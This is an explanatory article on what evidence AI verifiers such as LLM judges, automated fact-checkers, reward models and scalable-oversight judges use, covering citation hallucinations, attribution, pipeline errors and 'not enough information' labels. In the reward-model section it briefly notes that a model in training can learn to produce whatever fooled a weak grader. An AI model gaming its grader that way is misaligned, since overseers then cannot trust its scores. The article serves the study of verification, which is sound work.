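# What counts as adequate evidence when AI systems grade or verify claims

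## Verifiers, claims and kinds of evidence

An AI verifier is an AI system that judges whether to accept a claim or an answer. Most current verifiers are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to mark answers to test questions, check factual statements, score the output of other models during training, and help supervise AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. Every verifier applies some standard of evidence, even if its designers never wrote one down. It uses some material and ignores the rest, ranks some sources above others, and has to return some result even when it finds no source. A true claim can fail such a standard because the evidence for it is of a kind the verifier does not use, such as a neighbour's memory or a photograph in a drawer.

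### Four verifiers

An LLM grader, which researchers often call an "LLM judge", takes in a question, one or more responses and a set of marking criteria. It returns a score or a preference, usually with reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: a score for a single response, a choice between two responses, and a score against a reference answer, which helps when the grader may not know the facts. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), paired comparison is central to collecting preferences, while reward modelling and rubric-based grading need single scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), LLMs marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the official answer, the candidate's essay and the marking regulation, and returned one of eight tiers, a score and a paragraph of justification.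 The graders had no search tool, so anything else they knew of Thai law came from their training.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three LLM judges on seven public benchmarks and found that changing only the material shown to the judges made more difference than changing the judge, although the judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold. When another system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to respect, the answers got worse.

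An automated fact-checker also searches for evidence. *Generative AI and health misinformation* describes a workflow in which a model identifies the specific claims in a text, retrieves evidence on each, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and reports how certain that judgement is. The output is a label, often with reasons and links. A prompt in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* allows four labels from "false" to "true", plus "uncertain", and asks for the web domains behind the verdict. Other systems use "not enough information" (NEI) when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim. Some have no such label. One prompt in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) allows only "real" and "mis", and "mis" covers any document whose central figure the model could not corroborate from memory or by searching.

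A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it to predict human preferences, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, and then use its scores as feedback for another model. An ordinary LLM grader can also provide this feedback. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o compared answers to factual questions with the correct answers, and the model in training received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The paper warns that weaker graders may pass long, wrong answers. Such errors matter more in training than in an exam, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever fooled the grader.

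The last of the four is the judge in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than the supervisor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that could outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The judge is a person or a weaker AI system that receives a question, along with answers or arguments from stronger systems, and returns a verdict. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which case is more compelling, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate and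 giving the weaker overseer more computing resources as techniques, and cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier commits a false acceptance when it passes a false claim, and a false rejection when it marks down or refuses a true one. Reducing one error often increases the other. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a small test of five tools that look for invented or faulty references. The researchers ran the tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents, after checking by hand that 71 were sound and 33 were not. RefChecker missed only one of the bad references, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 good references and missed 15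 bad ones. HalRef did poorly on both counts, flagging 53 good references and missing nine bad ones.

Three documents are too few to rank the tools. The causes that Badalova and Mayr identify are more instructive. The tools misread references in PDF files, and the databases they use have gaps. A tool that works by lookup has difficulty distinguishing a real work that no database lists from an invented one.

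### Four questions about a source

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026), a paper on health information, separates three things a reader may assume on seeing a citation: that the source exists, that it supports the specific claim, and that it is adequate for the intended use. Peng and Feng add that a traceable source does not guarantee truth, so whether the claim is true is a fourth question. "Adequate" is broader than "reliable", since a sound study may concern the wrong patients, but reliability is the part that applies to claims in general.

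Whether a cited source exists looks like the easiest claim to check, and in law, database lookups now catch most invented cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study of legal citations, opens with a New York judge's 2023 decision to sanction two attorneys whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Outside law, invented references still get through in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that four collections would gain 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. That figure is the excess of unmatched references over the rate before LLMs came into use, projected from August to the end of the year, and it does not identify individual fakes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch,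 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Between 3 and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed, though the archive has gaps.

A search can mislead even when it finds something. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay describes asking the free version of ChatGPT about a non-existent paper that had collected 43 citations on Google Scholar. ChatGPT said the paper was real and pointed to a web page, but that page was from another journal and cited the same non-existent paper.

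A source can exist and still not support the claim. Verma reproduces a court filing that attributes a sentence about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*. The case is real and the reference is correct, but the sentence appears nowhere in the opinion, though it resembles legal principles discussed in that line of cases. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts similar failures in science into nine categories. To test how well LLMs detect such failures, Verma altered genuine legal citations in controlled ways. Fourteen model configurations caught 93 to 100% of the errors when the citation was changed to an unrelated case. When only the page number within the right case changed, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in legal briefs, because they accepted a page on the right topic as if it established the point. Some of those apparent misses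 may have been correct, since legal analysts who relabelled a sample agreed with the intended labels 84 to 88% of the time, but this disagreement is too small to explain the gap between the two kinds of error.

A source can support a claim and still be unreliable. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the clearest case. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by computer screens. In early 2024 her team posted two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was made up. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real. While the preprints were online, a sentence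 about bixonimania that linked to one of them would have passed checks that the source existed and that it supported the sentence.

Respectable sources can support a false claim. In 1921 the cytologist Painter concluded that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, counts at least 40 studies that confirmed the number over the next 33 years, until Tjio and Levan showed in 1956 that it is 46. A fact-checker with access to the whole literature of 1950 would have found dozens of real, clear expert sources for 48. Painter had noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. The correction came from better ways of growing cells and spreading out their chromosomes for counting. Peng and Feng point out that corroboration requires independent evidence, and forty counts that share the same technical difficulty are much weaker evidence than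 forty independent ones.

These failures also occur separately in large samples. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten search-equipped models and found that 30.6% distorted the source and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 distorted the source in 42.3% of its citations but used an unsuitable one in only 8.0%, while the rates for Claude Haiku were 12.3% and 30.1%. Across all models, 0.42% of citations failed on both counts and on a third, the fit between the source's purpose and the user's question. That is the rate expected if the three failures were independent, so a check for one tells a verifier little about the others. The paper judges suitability by type of source, so a careful blog post on medicine fails even though a mistaken page from a health agency passes.

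### Attribution and truth

Attribution means linking a claim to an identified source that supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) formally defined this as "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS), at a time when evaluators had no uniform way to test whether generated text was faithful to its source. Under this definition, a system produces a sentence s, to be read as of a given time, and supplies passages P from some body of material. The sentence is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

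In their running example, an encyclopaedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is attributable to that paragraph, although the reader has to do the subtraction. The meaning of "He was 25 years old" depends on the conversation, so the evaluator first restates it as a sentence that stands alone and then applies the test. In the human trials, annotators first judged whether they could understand an output, then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the output.

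Rashkin and colleagues explicitly avoided judging factuality. They treated the source as a given reference and left its quality to other measures. Suppose the encyclopaedia had misprinted 1968 as 1969. The false claim "Harrison was 26" would then pass the test, and the true claim "Harrison was 25" would fail. Separating attribution from truth is sensible for the tasks they had in mind, such as summarising a news article or describing a table, because the source comes with the task. It works much less well when a verifier checks an open claim about the world and treats "not attributable" as "not acceptable". One of the training prompts in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a grader decide whether a sentence needs a citation, and a sentence that needs one and lacks it scores 0 for citation recall even if it is true. The companion prompt for cited sentences is looser than AIS, because a snippet counts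 as relevant if it supports some of the sentence's key points.

### Testimony and evidence that is not text

In Rashkin and colleagues' AIS definition, K could be a set of web pages, a database or another kind of corpus. But much of what people know rests on material that nobody has put into a searchable collection.

Testimony is a person's report of what they saw, did, know or heard from others, offered as a reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about when a hearer may rely on it without further checks, but everyone has to rely on it. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe a case from Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to take the city's water from the Flint River. Residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic investigators later found alarmingly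 high levels of lead. The residents could not see lead, so their testimony established only that something was wrong with the water. The authorities' dismissal of that testimony was a false rejection with serious consequences.

Non-textual evidence includes photographs, audio, video, physical objects and instrument readings. Its weight depends heavily on provenance, the record of where an item came from and what anyone has done to it since. For example, a photograph may be able to settle a question only if its date and photographer are known.

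### Weighing evidence

Probability theory offers a common scale for such different things. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence E for a claim H is the probability of E if H is true, divided by the probability of E if H is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for this purpose. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the effect on belief:

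P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

In words, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

In Verma's figures for court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 36.5% of the citations with a wrong page and 4.1% of the valid ones, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 36.5 / 4.1, or about 8.9, in favour of an error. If half of the citations being checked have the wrong page, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to 8.9 to 1, a probability of about 0.90. GPT-4o flagged far more of the errors, 60.6%, but also 34.9% of the valid citations, so its ratio is only about 1.7 and a flag from it raises the probability only to about 0.63. The absence of a flag is also evidence, though often weak. When Claude Opus 4.6 does not flag a citation, the ratio is 63.5 / 95.9, or about 0.66, and the probability of an error falls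 from 0.50 to 0.40.

One can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided that each ratio accounts for the evidence already counted. For example, two witnesses who have never spoken to each other provide stronger evidence than two who have told the story together for years.

In an invented example, the claim is that a flood in 1987 reached a village school. Two residents remember it. One family has an undated photograph of the school with water around it. No web page mentions the event. Before any of this evidence, the probability of the claim is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1.

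The residents exist, and their reports, if true, establish the claim, but they may not be reliable after four decades. The photograph supports only the claim that water surrounded the school at some time, and it would need a date to tie it to 1987. The absence of a web page also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how likely anyone would have been to write online about a village flood in 1987 if it had happened.

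## Where fact-checking systems look for evidence

An automated fact-checker can weigh only what it retrieves from its evidence pool, the set of documents or records it can search. Designers usually fix this pool long before anyone makes the claim, and most pools consist of text.

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) recounts Vlachos and Riedel's 2014 description of how a human fact-checker typically checks a claim: extract the statements to check, construct suitable questions, obtain evidence from relevant sources, and reach a verdict. Automated systems imitate this process with much the same steps, and they can lose evidence at each one.

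### The pipeline, step by step

A system starts by splitting a text into separate claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides checking and correcting a chatbot's answer into eight steps. Its annotators broke 94 ChatGPT answers into 678 claims, each with a single property or fact to judge. They reworded the claims to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "Canada" in "It does not have a king". They then set aside claims that were not worth checking, such as opinions and obvious facts.

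Under their guidelines, annotators treat a claim about personal experience as uncheckable if no public web page bears on it, even if the claim states an objective fact, and they may leave the list of evidence empty. This reflects an assumption, stated in a footnote, that a statement is checkable if relevant documents exist in publicly available sources. The rule is sensible for ChatGPT's answers because ChatGPT has no personal past to report. But Wang and colleagues also offer the framework for checking documents that people write, where a witness's report can be excluded before any search begins because nobody has published it.

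Next the system writes search queries, which may use the claim itself, the names in it, or questions about parts of it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", to show how a search can miss evidence. Establishing the claim takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the last passage shares with the claim is "France", so a search for the claim's own words may well miss it. Such a search may also miss evidence that uses another name or is in another language.

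Retrieval then ranks the passages in the pool. Pavlíček and colleagues' system can match words, compare numerical representations of meaning, or combine the two, and it returns at most 40 passages. Unpublished material cannot appear among them. Nakov and colleagues note that many governments choose not to publish reliable official statistics, which makes some statistical claims virtually impossible to verify. Retrieval nearly always returns some passages, but they may be irrelevant. In Factcheck-Bench, the automatic search supplied five passages for each claim worth checking, 3,305 in all, and annotators judged 2,057 of them (62%) irrelevant.

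In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, the judge receives a packet of only eight candidate passages at most, with up to 2,400 characters per passage and 16,000 characters in total, or very roughly 2,500 words. The program chooses the packet again whenever new candidates arrive, so a new passage can displace one of the three links in the Acme argument. Such a limit is most harmful when the evidence consists of many small pieces.

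Finally, the judge reads the claim and the packet and returns a verdict, which the program may check against further rules. One rule requires the judge to have marked at least one passage as supporting the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. In two cases, a pair of passages together established a claim, but the judge marked each as partial support, so the rule replaced a correct verdict with "not enough information" (NEI). Two recollections and an undated photograph could fail the same way, even if they reached the packet.

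### Four kinds of evidence pool

Wikipedia is the best-known source of evidence, largely because of the 2018 benchmark FEVER (Fact Extraction and Verification). FEVER derives its claims from Wikipedia sentences, and a system has to find the sentences that support or refute each claim, or report that none do. The Wikipedia snapshot distributed with FEVER has 5.4 million pages, which Pavlíček and colleagues split into 20.8 million passages. Because the claims also come from Wikipedia, a high FEVER score is weak evidence of how a system would handle claims about events that Wikipedia omits.

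AVeriTeC (Automated Verification of Textual Claims, 2023) uses real-world claims. Annotators wrote questions and answers about each claim from web pages, and each claim comes with a collection of archived web documents for systems to search. The collections for the hundred claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used hold 72,768 documents, but most of the collections lack at least one page that the annotators cited. Of the 99 claims for which annotators cited web pages, only 39 have every cited page in their collection, and 33 have none.

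Live web search gives verifiers more evidence than Wikipedia alone. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the evidence source by running the same verifiers with Wikipedia and with pages found through Google. Switching from Wikipedia to the web raised the share of true claims recognised as true from 67% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 74% to 80% for a version of Meta's LLaMA. The share of false claims caught rose only from 60% to 62% for GPT-3.5 and did not change for LLaMA. Limiting the evidence to Wikipedia therefore made the verifiers miss more true claims without helping them catch false ones. These models are from 2023 and the absolute rates are out of date, but better models would probably still be limited by what Wikipedia contains.

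Live search results change from day to day, and they may include somebody else's verdict on the claim instead of evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a finding by Glockner and colleagues that such verdicts had leaked into the evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset built from the web. They also cite a study by Tian and colleagues in which a web-searching agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims.

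A closed document store is a fixed collection that the operator has chosen, such as a company's files. Nakov and colleagues describe a 2013 competition in which systems looked for evidence in 50,000 books, and others in which they searched a database or a set of tables. A table of official statistics is well suited to checking a claim that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017. A closed store can also hold material that was never published on the web, such as a council's minutes.

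### Search errors and judgement errors

A fact-checker may give a wrong verdict because it failed to find the right evidence or because it misread the evidence it found. In a November 2026 study, Pavlíček and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from its adversarially written successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC, and checked each claim against a small pool of evidence and a full one. The small pools held only evidence that annotators had selected: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and the annotators' own answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full pools were the Wikipedia snapshot and the archived web pages. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters judged every claim, with the same limits on the packet of evidence it received. The researchers saved every packet so they could trace whether the annotated evidence had reached the model.

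With the small pools, a single search delivered the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. With the full pools it got 90 wrong, and the errors moved upstream:

| Errors on claims with annotated evidence | Small pools | Full pools |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the pool | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the pool but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
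| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence in the packet, wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The two columns measure slightly different things. For AVeriTeC's full pools, "complete" means only that the system retrieved some passage from every cited page, though not necessarily the relevant one. A missing page also may not have caused the error, since another document might have provided adequate evidence.

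Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The breakdown does not support false rejections as the main cause. On the Wikipedia claims that had evidence, accuracy barely changed. The loss there was on claims whose correct label was NEI, because the judge now had pages on the subject and returned a definite verdict. On AVeriTeC, the system passed 14 of the 21 supported claims, down from 17, and correctly labelled 20 of the 66 refuted claims, down from 42. The sample of 21 supported claims is too small to establish how often a gap in the evidence pool causes the system to fail a true claim.

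More elaborate searching did not recover the loss. The most elaborate procedure, an agent that chose its own searches, made roughly eight to eleven model calls per claim against the full pools, compared with about one for a single search. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate than the single search, a difference within the margin of error. On FEVER, it found the complete evidence for 48 claims but included it in the final packet for only 43. A simpler procedure, which checks whether the packet is sufficient and searches again if not, gained one to four points in one rerun.

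Reading errors matter just as much when true claims fail. With the small pools, 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted ended as NEI, although the packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge reached no verdict on 15 of those 33, and a rule overrode its verdict on the other 18. The most damaging rule concerned reported speech. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the passages established who had said what, and when. This rule blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered it because the program took "states" for a verb.

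A developer could fix that bug in an afternoon, but the judge's tendency to leave claims undecided may be harder to remove. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same evidence packets to ten open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Every model left some claims undecided that the annotators had settled, from 17 to 82 out of 215, and the 9-billion-parameter model left the fewest. The researchers did not check whether the packets were sufficient, and none of the ten is a leading commercial model. They also used the 293 main claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new claims.

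### How professional fact-checkers work

Two interview studies allow a comparison with professional fact-checkers. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (*Autonomation, not Automation*, 2022) interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, then surveyed 24 representatives of fact-checking organisations in 20 European countries. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (*Show Me the Work*, 2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The two studies agree closely, though both samples are small and both rely on what people say about their own work.

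The interviewees look for primary sources. In the interviews by Hrckova and colleagues, these are mostly official statistics, information on the websites of governments, companies and charities, and original research. Warren and colleagues add court documents, photographs and videos of an alleged event, and the person who appears to be the source of the claim. News reports rank low, although they are useful for background or for establishing that somebody said something in public. A Polish fact-checker told Hrckova and colleagues, "The media is not our sources". The main exception to the preference for primary sources is a fact-check by another organisation.

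Wikipedia ranks lower still. The fact-checkers in the Central European study never used it as evidence or considered it credible, and Hrckova and colleagues conclude that tools trained or tested only on Wikipedia and mass media will never be sufficient for these professionals. Warren and colleagues themselves, rather than their interviewees, class Wikipedia among the secondary sources that automated systems rely on. The interviewees object to secondary sources in general because, as one put it, "media will provide interpretation".

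Fact-checkers also consult experts, request data or clarification from officials, and sometimes confront the person who made a claim and ask for proof. Officials choose their words carefully, which slows the work down. A Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues that she had asked environmental experts whether a figure she could not verify herself was realistic. Replies like these are new evidence that was not in any existing collection when the check began. Fact-checkers also use recorded interviews to establish whether a politician really said the words that an opponent attributes to them, and they may watch hours of video without finding anything.

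Fact-checkers describe consulting mostly officials, experts and the people who made the claims. Their practice is more open to testimony than the automated pipeline, but mainly from people with a title, and a villager's memory of high water would fit less easily.

The interviewees doubt automated verdicts, not automated search. In the survey, finding evidence in official documents, videos and statistics was among the biggest problems, and Hrckova and colleagues see it as a prime candidate for AI support. *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society* (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026) reports a similar result from 29 more recent interviews, in which fact-checkers credited AI tools with speed and scale but worried about bias and a limited ability to handle context. Warren and colleagues consider the need to ask people for evidence a much harder challenge for automated systems than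 search. A system would have to detect that evidence is missing, then explain what is missing so that a person could ask for it.

### The case for text-only pools

There are still good reasons to restrict a verifier to documents, and one comes from fact-checkers. All ten whom Warren and colleagues interviewed stressed linking to sources so that readers can repeat the check. One wanted readers to be able to "trace every step that we took", and three preferred free tools partly because readers can use them too. A telephone call does not meet this standard, because a reader who calls the same official may get a different answer or no answer.

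Time and money also limit where fact-checking systems look for evidence. Without special software, Wang and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer by hand, and more than four hours for a 400-word answer. They put the cost of automatic evaluation at upwards of $30 to $50 per hundred answers. Telephoning people to check claims is impractical for a reward model that scores thousands of responses during training.

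Using documents as evidence also makes errors easier to trace. Pavlíček and colleagues could work out where their system went wrong only because they had saved the text given to the judge.

A verifier that took people at their word would be easy to fool. Stremlau and colleagues recount that after the 2024 floods in Valencia, a rumour spread about hidden deaths in a parking structure. People who believe in a cover-up expect records to be missing, so the lack of documents does not make them doubt the rumour. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es responded with what it calls an "argument-check", which tests the premises that would have to hold for the story to be true.

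These are strong arguments for keeping records, but weaker ones for admitting only evidence that is already on the web. A dated note or recording of a conversation with a named witness is also a record, even if the conversation can't be repeated exactly. Checks on saved evidence aren't fully repeatable either. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their judge the same 293 requests and evidence a second time, 20 verdicts changed. The more serious weakness is that a saved packet shows what the judge read but not what was missing from the pool. If a true claim fails because its evidence was never in the pool, the log can look the same as one from a careful check.

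### The flood claim in the pipeline

Suppose one of the two residents in the flood example writes, "The flood of 1987 reached our school. My neighbour remembers it too, and the baker's family has a photograph."

The system splits this into three claims and replaces "our school" with the name of the school and the village. The claims about the neighbour's memory and the baker's photograph are about private matters that no web page mentions. Under the Factcheck-Bench guidelines they are uncheckable, and their evidence lists stay empty. But these two claims were the evidence for the first one, so treating them as separate claims to check leaves the first claim without its support.

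It then searches for the village, the school, "flood" and "1987". Wikipedia has a short article on the village, with its population and the date of its church. Live search finds the school's term dates and a page about a flood in another valley. A closed store of local newspapers might contain a report from the time, but nobody has scanned them. A fact-checker of the kind Hrckova and colleagues interviewed might now ask to see the photograph and write to the council or the water authority. The pipeline has no such step, so it discards the irrelevant passages and passes an empty packet to the judge, which still has to return a verdict.

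## What a verifier concludes when it finds nothing

Most fact-checking benchmarks let the judge choose among three verdicts: supported if the evidence establishes the claim, refuted if it establishes the opposite, and NEI (not enough information) if it does neither. A judge given no evidence on a claim about a 1987 flood should choose NEI. If someone then added a scanned newspaper page from 1987 to the evidence pool, the claim could become supported, although nothing about the flood would have changed.

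Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, define an example as a claim c, a set of evidence E and a label y, which is SUPPORT, REFUTE or NEI (not enough information). The NEI label applies to the pair (c, E), not to c alone, so a report that a claim is NEI is incomplete unless it also states what evidence the judge had.

The verdict on a claim can depend on which evidence the verifier sees. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) labels each of 800 claims that reviewers made about machine-learning papers twice, once from the paper and once from the authors' discussion with the reviewers. Two LLMs proposed the labels and a person settled their disagreements. The paper left 359 claims "Not Determined", Peerify's version of NEI, while the discussion left only 84. The two labels matched for only 175 claims. The discussion addresses many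 points that the paper does not, though it is not necessarily better evidence, since authors have an interest in denying criticism.

### Teaching a verifier to recognise insufficient evidence

To train or test a verifier on NEI, developers need claims paired with inadequate evidence, and they usually have to construct the pairs. The easiest way is to leave the evidence field empty or fill it with a fixed marker. Qiu and colleagues tested what a verifier learns from such examples, using a procedure they call NEI-CAP. They built five versions of SciFact, a benchmark of expert-written scientific claims with research abstracts as evidence. The versions had the same mix of test cases (76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI) and differed only in the evidence for the NEI cases.

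The next step required hard cases, in which the evidence is about the claim but does not settle it. Two annotators examined 250 candidates. In 27, the evidence did settle the claim, supporting it in 14 and refuting it in 13, so about one in nine deliberate attempts to construct insufficient evidence failed. The annotators classed 195 of the remaining 223 as hard, and 54 of those were in the test set, which the models had not trained on.

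The main model was DeBERTa, a small language model that classifies text instead of generating it. The table gives its results on the 54 hard cases, averaged over training runs. The correct answer is NEI for all 54.

| Insufficient evidence seen in training | Answered NEI | Answered "supported" | Answered "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed or empty placeholder | 0.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Indecisive sentences from predictable positions | 0.0% | 90.7% | 9.3% |
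| Passages on unrelated subjects | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Passages that share many words with the claim | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Indecisive passages from a paper cited for the claim | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The verifier trained on placeholders had a perfect score on placeholder cases but recognised none of the 54 hard ones, giving "not enough information" (NEI) an average probability of 1.3%. Two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, failed in the same way. The models had learned to detect missing text. When text was present and on the right subject, they mostly labelled it as support, so this failure mainly leads to false acceptances.

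In the flood example, the page about a flood in another valley is this hard kind of evidence. If the program discards the page, a verifier trained on placeholders receives an empty packet and correctly answers NEI, but if the program passes the page on, the same verifier will probably label the claim supported.

Training on harder examples made verifiers much better at recognizing hard cases. Training on a mix of the three easy constructions raised recognition of these cases to only 17.8%, while training on the two hard ones raised it to 77.0% and training on all five raised it to 91.5%. The verifier trained on all five was still better at easy cases. Its F1 score for NEI (not enough information), which combines how many NEI cases it finds with how often its NEI answers are right, was 0.90 on placeholders and 0.80 on both hard constructions.

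The failure varies across hard cases. On another set of 114 human-checked cases, where the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the decisive evidence, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 89.8%. The insufficient evidence averaged about one sentence, against eleven in the main audit, so the model probably did well because short text resembled a placeholder. A shortcut of this sort can also make a model misjudge true claims. SciBERT, trained on sentences from predictable positions, answered "not enough information" (NEI) on all 114 cases, but it gave the right verdict only 0.6% of the time when the same claims came with evidence that settled them.

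General-purpose chat models start out better at recognising when evidence is insufficient. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, recognised 52 of the 54 hard cases without any special training. It did so partly by answering NEI too often, in 45.3% of all test cases when 34.5% was correct. This resembles the indecision that Pavlíček and colleagues saw in their ten open models. Fine-tuning on placeholders cut its recognition of the hard cases to 1.1%. Fine-tuning on all five constructions left it at 85.6% and brought its overall share of NEI answers to 34.3%, close to the correct 34.5%. Fifty-four cases from one scientific benchmark are enough to establish effects this large, but they don't show how a current frontier model would behave after similar training.

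### Silence and contradiction

A verifier can also treat a claim as contradicted when the evidence it has read is relevant but neither supports nor contradicts the claim. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) has an explicit rule against this. Three language models wrote roughly 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory, and GPT-4.1-nano then judged claims from samples of the articles as "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", using evidence from Wikipedia and a curated list of 133 web domains. The judge's instructions state that "Absence of evidence is NOT evidence of absence" and allow "refuted" only when the evidence contains an explicit statement incompatible with the claim.

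Their prompt illustrates the rule with the claim that a school was founded in 1920. Evidence that the school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim, while evidence that it is in Paris and offers art programmes is insufficient because it does not address the date.

Saeed and Razniewski use the rule because, they write, a naive judge would otherwise conflate evidence that does not mention something with evidence that refutes it. That would inflate the rate of false claims and hide the difference between a gap in the record and an error. Besides instructing the judge, they used a program that changed "refuted" to "insufficient" when the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the initial refutations. A human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones but only 82% of the "refuted" ones. Saeed and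 Razniewski attribute the lower figure to the same confusion.

In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia had a page on 567 of the subjects. In those articles, the judge found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable. With only two labels, supported and unsupported, nearly a third of the claims would have counted as failures. The unverifiable share rose from 4% for subjects one link away from the starting article to 43% for subjects six links away, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%.

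Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evaluation simply cannot check what it knows about them. The figures do not establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure person is also unlikely to be explicitly contradicted. Some unknown part of the 43% may therefore be false. The rule prevents a verifier from treating a lack of evidence as a refutation, but it does not show which unrecorded claims are true.

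Peerify, by contrast, allows an absence to count against a claim. Its verifiers choose among four labels, and "Not Supported" applies when the manuscript contradicts the claim or when the asserted content is "demonstrably absent". If a reviewer writes that the authors tested their method on a certain dataset and the paper reports no such test, the claim is false, because a paper's experiments ought to appear in the paper. Absence can also establish a claim. One of the labelling prompts gives the example of a reviewer who complains that a comparison is missing, and the complaint is correct if the paper omits it.

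"Not Determined" also covers cases where "the relevant evidence is absent without any contradicting assertion". A verifier must therefore decide whether an absence is demonstrable or merely apparent, with little guidance from the definitions. It can demonstrate an absence by reading the full manuscript but not by reading ten retrieved passages, yet Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used the same label definitions in both settings. The LLMs that proposed the reference labels were given a different instruction, to label a claim "Contradicted" only if the paper contradicted it. A verifier could therefore follow its own instructions about absence and still disagree with the reference label. The best verifier matched 51% of the labels based on the manuscript, and the difference in instructions may explain some of the errors.

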